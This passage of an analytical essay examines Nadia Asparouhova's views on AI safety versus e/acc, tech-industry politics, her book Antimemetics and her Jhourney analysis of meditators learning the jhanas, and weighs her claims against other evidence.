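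The same method could also be used against e/acc. Andreessen, one of its best-known sympathisers, invests in tech companies and stands to gain from light regulation. Asparouhova mentioned suspicions that the laboratories were seeking favourable rules, but when she discussed e/acc, she focused on engineers who wanted to regain their self-respect.

Asparouhova was writing about why a culture had changed, and motives are proper evidence for that. But they are not enough to support her verdict that a reaction against caution was overdue, because that depends partly on whether the caution was justified, which she did not address.

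She also wrote that technologists were being cautious "before any demonstrable harm has been done." This was too broad even then. Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software misidentified him, and her own essay mentions people alarmed by algorithmic bias. If she meant harm from general-purpose models like ChatGPT, there have been reports of such harm since. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. The same year Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in attacks on about thirty organisations.

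As of late 2026, nothing has happened on the scale the extinction statement warned of, even though the laboratories never took the proposed six-month pause and have built far stronger models. Accelerationists can cite this, but it is weak evidence against the warning, because the signatories wanted time to prepare and had not predicted a disaster by a particular date. Anyone who fears an irreversible outcome also has to act before there is proof. Biologists did so in the mid-1970s, when they paused certain gene-splicing experiments and met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules, although no accident had prompted them. Asparouhova was right that such caution is rare among technologists, but that doesn't make it a panic.

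### AI safety and e/acc as idea machines

Asparouhova did not apply her checklist to AI safety or e/acc, so the judgements that follow use her criteria but are not hers. AI safety has an ideology, a community with its own forums and research institutes, an agenda that runs from technical research to audits and regulation, and large funders, many of whom also fund EA. It is less clear whether AI safety is a machine or a movement in her terms. If it exists to solve one problem, it is a movement that EA's machine has accelerated. It has also kept some of the character of a club. In 2026, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer, still described a technical community focused on existential risk.

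In early 2024, e/acc did not meet her criteria for an idea machine. It had an ideology and a community but, as she said, no agenda, and the prominent investors who put "e/acc" in their online profiles were not necessarily funding anything. Yet some of what its supporters wanted advanced quickly through politics. Andreessen backed Donald Trump in 2024 and became one of the best-known tech figures around the new administration. In 2022 Asparouhova had expected his It's Time to Build to have limited lasting cultural impact because it lacked a recognisable community and support organisations. That may still prove correct, but her framework barely covers people rich enough to take their ideas directly to a president.

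She does not appear to have written another essay on AI risk. Her main essay of 2025 mentions AI only as something tech leaders openly fight about, and her book of that year, *Antimemetics*, comes closest to the subject in its remarks on highly contagious causes. In February 2026, the newest post on her blog was still *Does meditation experience improve success with the jhanas?* (2024).

### Tech's elites and the Californian Ideology

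Asparouhova had set out the contrast between Davos and the startup world at length in Tablet Magazine's *Silicon Valley's Civil War* (2023). The Davos elite, in her telling, made its money in finance, consulting and early tech, and treats social problems as management exercises. Its challengers, including Andreessen, Musk and Thiel, prize talent over credentials and prefer to go around institutions. She denied that this was simply left against right, citing Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, who attacked San Francisco's progressives while calling himself a lifelong Democrat. Her example of a globalist class turning the American government to its own ends was the FBI's demand for access to data on Apple and Google products, which is an odd choice because the FBI is a national police agency and Apple, which refused, is a multinational. Unpopular Front's *Big Tech's Class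 War Politics* describes a different war, between owners and educated employees. On this reading, Musk's dismissal of managers at Twitter and his later campaign against the civil service were parts of the same attack on a professional class that had begun to unionise. This explains better than Asparouhova's account why so much of the anger fell on ordinary staff, but it explains less well why billionaires fell out with one another.

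Asparouhova's *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (American Affairs, May 2025) challenged a famous 1990s essay in which Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described Silicon Valley as a blend of counterculture and free-market libertarianism. Her best evidence was a 2017 survey in which only 24 percent of tech leaders wanted a hands-off government, against 44 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. The tech leaders favoured higher taxes on the rich and universal health care, but 82 percent thought it was too hard to fire workers. She argued that tech had never fully belonged to the Democrats and that talk of a "rightward shift" was mistaken. She now saw tech as a set of quarrelling movements, still in adolescence, that wanted a government able to build things. Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, replied in effect that the old ideology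 had come back, if it had ever left. He pointed to mass layoffs of the teams that police social media, the embrace of military contracts, and Andreessen's remark that the Californian ideology "was real and correct." The survey is evidence against calling tech strictly libertarian, but it dates from 2017, so it can't show whether tech moved right afterwards. Its findings on firing and unions also fit Schneider's complaint that the industry dislikes collective power.

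Later reports make it harder to argue that this class is maturing. Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* (2026) describes the shift as noticeable even at a literary happy hour in San Francisco. Asparouhova had hoped that tech and social conservatives shared a wish to build, but a contributor to The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* judged that their partnership had collapsed within a year, with tech's priorities "firmly in the driver's seat." A guest on a podcast from The Argument described "a sense of embarrassment and a sense of retreat" among some in tech after a year of Trump's second term.

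Asparouhova had warned in American Affairs that without a coherent vision, tech's reactionary attitudes could look like nihilism, and that distrust of institutions would not win over the public. The political scientist Henry Farrell criticized the Silicon Valley right more sharply in the same journal before the 2024 election. In his summary on Programmable Mutter, *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, he wrote that the movement's thinkers had become "drunk on" their own business model, and that the progress they wanted required an open society, including the criticism they were trying to escape.

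## The book Antimemetics and research on meditation, 2024–2026

The word "antimeme" comes from science fiction. Sam Hughes, a software developer who writes as qntm (pronounced "quantum"), built a horror story around it on the SCP Wiki, a website where volunteers write mock scientific files about the paranormal. In *There Is No Antimemetics Division*, researchers can examine a monster called SCP-055 and take notes on it, but they forget it once they leave its chamber. In Scientific American's *This sci-fi novel asks—can what you will never know kill you?*, Hughes defined an antimeme more plainly as an idea that "doesn't catch on and is difficult to spread," perhaps because it is complicated, secret or taboo.

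After reading the story, Asparouhova began looking for antimemes in ordinary life. In *Exploring "Antimemetics" with author Nadia Asparouhova*, a Q&A by Metalabel, which sells her book, she recalled that she "sat on these ideas for three years" before she found the Dark Forest Collective, a small publisher she thought would understand them. Her essay on idea machines had explained how ideas attract members and money. In the 168-page paperback *Antimemetics*, Asparouhova (2025) asks why some important ideas attract neither.

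### Memes, antimemes and supermemes

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that people copy from one another, such as a tune or a belief. Asparouhova uses the word for ideas that spread fast but matter little. Munger quotes her definition of antimemes in *The antimeme is the message of the medium* as "ideas that resist being remembered, comprehended, or engaged with, despite their significance." A supermeme spreads as easily as a meme, but people consider it hugely important and can't stop thinking about it.

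| | Matters little | Matters a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads easily | Meme: a funny video | Supermeme: the climate crisis |
| Spreads with difficulty | Trivia: who won a state legislative race in 1838 | Antimeme: making a will |

The trivia example comes from a review, Shivar's *Antimemetics by Nadia Asparouhova*, and the others are Asparouhova's.

Her measure of importance changes from one cell to another. Supermemes qualify as important because people perceive them as consequential, which a survey could check. But an antimeme has to be consequential even though people hardly think about it, so someone else must judge its importance. In Lux Capital's *Nadia Asparouhova on ANTIMEMETICS*, a podcast interview recorded before the book was published, she said that antimemes spread slowly "because they are so consequential." That can't be the whole reason, since supermemes seem at least as consequential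 and spread quickly.

### Why an idea might not spread

Asparouhova borrowed her model from epidemiology. The essay *Antimemetics: An Essential Field Guide* explains the model's three factors: how willing people are to pass an idea on (the transmission rate), how strongly they resist taking it in (immunity), and how long it stays with them (the symptomatic period). For example, people gladly share and watch a cat video but forget it almost at once.

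A taboo lowers the transmission rate, because anyone who repeats the idea may face social penalties. People can still hold the idea privately for years, until enough others are willing to hear it. Discomfort and boredom raise immunity instead. People put off making a will because few like to picture their own death. Congdon, who reviewed the book on his blog, gives terms of service as an example of boredom, since people click "approve" and never think about them again.

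Other ideas are inoffensive but have no one to keep raising them. Asparouhova distinguishes truth-tellers, who say the awkward thing aloud, from champions, who stay with a cause long enough to get something done. She saw something of the truth-teller in her own career. Several employers hired her for a specific job, but she became what the investor Katherine Boyle calls the "interesting person," someone with enough distance to say what managers and ordinary staff could not. She told Lux Capital she wasn't necessarily proud of this.

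Asparouhova believes that people now save many of their most interesting ideas for group chats, because public platforms reward virality and punish mistakes. Yancey Strickler, her editor, had called this retreat the "dark forest" in 2019, after a science fiction series in which civilisations survive by hiding. Friends in a chat can work on a risky idea before strangers attack it, but the same privacy keeps the idea from spreading. She doesn't expect public platforms to disappear, and thinks it would be wrong to ignore them. In July 2025, in the podcast episode *Ideas that Infect*, she suggested how people might return to public discussion.

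The evidence for this shift is thin because outsiders can't read other people's messages, and Asparouhova admitted that she really knew only her own. Leaks provide some support for her claim. Two days before her book came out, the editor of The Atlantic revealed that American officials had mistakenly added him to a Signal chat about air strikes on Yemen. Serious business clearly happens in private chats, but the ideas in them aren't necessarily better than those people post in public.

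### Forgetting about daylight saving time

Asparouhova's most developed example in the interview is the campaign to stop changing the clocks. When Americans lose an hour of sleep on a Sunday in March, they complain, journalists write about it, and people discover that most of their friends would also like to stop. The idea spreads easily then, but she says people forget about it two days later. Anyone still talking about it in July seems strange, and few people campaign year-round, so the complaints start again in November without any progress since March.

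She overstated the support in Congress for abolishing clock changes when she called it unanimous. The Senate passed a bill without objection in 2022 to make daylight saving time permanent, but the House never voted on it. People who dislike changing the clocks disagree about which time to keep, and permanent daylight time brings dark winter mornings. The country tried it in January 1974, and Congress reversed it before the next winter. Forgetting may explain why the pressure fades, but someone who campaigned on the issue all year would still have to settle that disagreement. The economist Anthony Downs had already described this pattern in 1972 as the "issue-attention cycle," in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem and then loses interest.

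### AI risk as a supermeme

In the Lux Capital interview, Asparouhova named "existential threats from artificial intelligence" as a supermeme, along with the climate crisis and population decline. She said that such ideas appeal to a deeply held value, seem to threaten the whole world and have no fixed date. People keep thinking about them because they fear the consequences of ignoring the threat and being wrong.

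She said she had only "medium confidence" in her views and felt "really conflicted" about what to do. People need causes to live for, she said, and some supermemes might have "a little bit of truth" to them. She gave climate change as an example but did not discuss how much truth there was in AI risk. She advised trying to forget a little, or choosing a specific task with a clear end, as Operation Warp Speed did when it set out to develop a Covid-19 vaccine. She is harsher about supermemes in general in the book. In a passage reproduced in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, she calls them "intellectual sinkholes" that leave little attention for anything else.

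This develops her earlier remarks about "doomer industries" and has the same weakness. A fear can take hold because it is catchy or because the danger is real, and the label fits both cases. The threat of nuclear war in the 1950s met all her criteria, and public alarm about nuclear tests helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned them in the atmosphere. Choosing a specific task is good advice, and researchers worried about AI can, for example, test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Forgetting a little is good advice only if the threat is small or somebody else is dealing with it.

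### Is the category too vague?

Reviewers disagreed about how much the new vocabulary adds. Shivar found the grid "genuinely useful" but the second half of the book dense. Congdon finished it in a few bus rides and recommended keeping a log of neglected ideas, but found the book "hard to pin down" and joked that it was itself antimemetic. Deane Barker called it "a little weird and vague" and thought it did little to improve on obvious explanations such as political pressure and the wish to keep secrets. Munger observed that "antimeme" had become a meme in certain circles. The New Yorker ran a review essay by Gideon Lewis-Kraus.

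Barker's objection resembles an old objection to memes. *Darwinian Creativity and Memetics*, a book review, quotes the science writer Martin Gardner, who called the meme "so broadly defined by its proponents as to be a useless concept" and predicted that people would soon forget it. The word became widely used, but memetics never became an established science, and its main journal closed in 2005.

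For "antimeme" to do better, it has to mean something other than an idea that is obscure, private or bad. Obscurity should be the easiest to rule out, because telling people about an obscure idea may be enough to start it spreading, whereas an antimeme should stall even after they hear it. To test this, a researcher could give volunteers several ideas of similar length and familiarity, then ask a week later which ones they remembered and had mentioned to anyone.

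Secrets need a different test. The *Field Guide* counts bank passwords as antimemes, but people have good reason to keep those to themselves. An anonymous survey should draw out taboo opinions but not passwords. Social scientists already use anonymous surveys this way, and the economist Timur Kuran calls hiding one's real opinion under social pressure "preference falsification."

It is harder to show that an idea failed for a reason other than being bad. Someone would have to rate its importance before knowing whether it caught on. Otherwise the category fills up with ideas that eventually won, such as gay marriage, which the *Field Guide* describes as antimemetic in the early 2000s. Gay marriage was unpopular then, but Americans argued about it constantly, and eleven states voted to ban it on a single day in November 2004. Making a will is a better candidate because its value is clear and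 many people still avoid it, though they have absorbed the idea and are avoiding the chore.

The model doesn't group these cases together either. People freely repeat complaints about the clocks and soon forget them, as they do with a cat video, but they seldom repeat a taboo and may remember it for years. The term "antimeme" is useful for asking why a known problem goes unsolved, but these problems seem to persist for different reasons, most of which already had names.

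### The jhanas

In early 2024 Asparouhova pitched a magazine an article about a Twitter subculture interested in the jhanas, the eight states of deep absorption in Buddhist tradition that meditators reach through concentration. The resulting article, *Manufacturing Bliss*, published in Asterisk, describes the first four as a progression from euphoria to joy, contentment and peacefulness, and the later ones as more dissociative. The basic technique is to find something that sparks a pleasant feeling, then concentrate until the feeling grows.

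A fifth-century Buddhist text warned that only one person in a hundred or a thousand could manage each step. In the 1980s the Buddhist nun Ayya Khema began teaching a more attainable version of the jhanas, and Sparby (2024) notes that several recent manuals treat them as something everyone can practise in principle. Stephen Zerfas, a former software engineer, co-founded Jhourney to help more people reach them, and planned a product that would use brain signals to show users their progress. As part of the research for it, he and his colleagues began teaching beginners at week-long retreats. Zerfas had hoped that about 30 percent would succeed and reported that 70 percent did, with fewer than 40 hours of practice.

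Asparouhova declined his invitation twice before she went. She believed that she entered the first jhana in her first hour. In her later guide, *How to do the jhanas*, she estimated that she had meditated for about 30 hours before trying them. She reported going through all nine states, counting a final loss of consciousness as one of them, with just over 20 hours of practice.

Asparouhova wondered why something so pleasant had spread so little. One practitioner told her that the jhanas had an "anti-mimetic effect," because people lose interest once they have had their fill and don't try to convert others. She avoided telling friends about the retreat in case they thought her crazy or naive. Both explanations fit her book, but her own history of the practice also suggests a third, that Buddhist authorities reserved the jhanas for monks for centuries and many modern teachers discouraged them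 as a distraction.

### The Jhourney analysis

In June 2024 Asparouhova published an analysis with Jhourney of whether experienced meditators do better at learning the jhanas. It covered 81 people, all new to the jhanas, who had attended a retreat between September 2023 and April 2024. They reported their lifetime hours of meditation, their weekly hours over the previous six months, and whether they had been on a retreat before. She compared these answers with whether they reached a jhana, how far they progressed, and whether they could enter one at will by the end of the retreat.

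Beginners and experienced meditators succeeded at nearly the same rate. Among those who succeeded, the experienced group tended to get further, especially people who had been on a retreat. But she found no significant correlation between any measure of experience and any measure of success. She concluded that teachers should be careful about calling the jhanas "advanced," since the word might deter people who could manage them. She suspected that success depends on the ability to call up a pleasant feeling and keep one's attention on it, and that hours of practice are a poor measure of that ability.

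Asparouhova acknowledged that people misremember their lifetime hours of meditation and that she could not control for differences in the retreats' format, teachers and participants. She gave a margin of error of 8.09 percentage points. The margin for a difference between two groups is wider, roughly 20 points if the sample splits into halves and about 70 percent succeed. With 81 people, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.22 to be statistically significant. Her result is therefore evidence against a strong link between experience and success, but she could easily have missed a modest one.

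"Beginner" is a loose term here too, because the cut-off was the median of 300 lifetime hours. Someone with 250 hours counted as a beginner, so the comparison doesn't show how complete novices do. Success also depended on whether participants' descriptions matched the usual markers of a jhana. At the retreat Asparouhova attended, she discussed her sensations with the company's staff every day, and Zerfas confirmed which states she had reached.

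Jhourney sells retreats to beginners, so it stands to gain from a finding that beginners do as well as anyone. The participants were its customers, and Asparouhova thanked both its founders in the post. She disclosed that the company had taught her and wrote that the views were her own. The finding may well be right, but researchers with no stake in the company should try to replicate it with a larger sample.

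Laboratory studies have not yet settled whether beginners reach the same states as experts. *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation*, a brain-imaging study, examined one 52-year-old teacher with at least 20,000 hours of practice. Two of the three earlier studies that Asparouhova described in Asterisk also had a single subject. Meditators still argue about whether the modern practice is a watered-down form of the original.

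Since the two jhana posts of June 2024, Asparouhova has published *Antimemetics* and her American Affairs essay, and given interviews about the book. In July 2026 she listed advanced meditation as her current subject and was working on an education initiative with the Meditation Research Program at Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital. Matthew Sacchet, who directs the program, co-wrote one of the single-subject studies. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Diving into the Deep End of Meditation Research*, he wants to make it easier for anyone to reach the states that advanced meditators sometimes attain.
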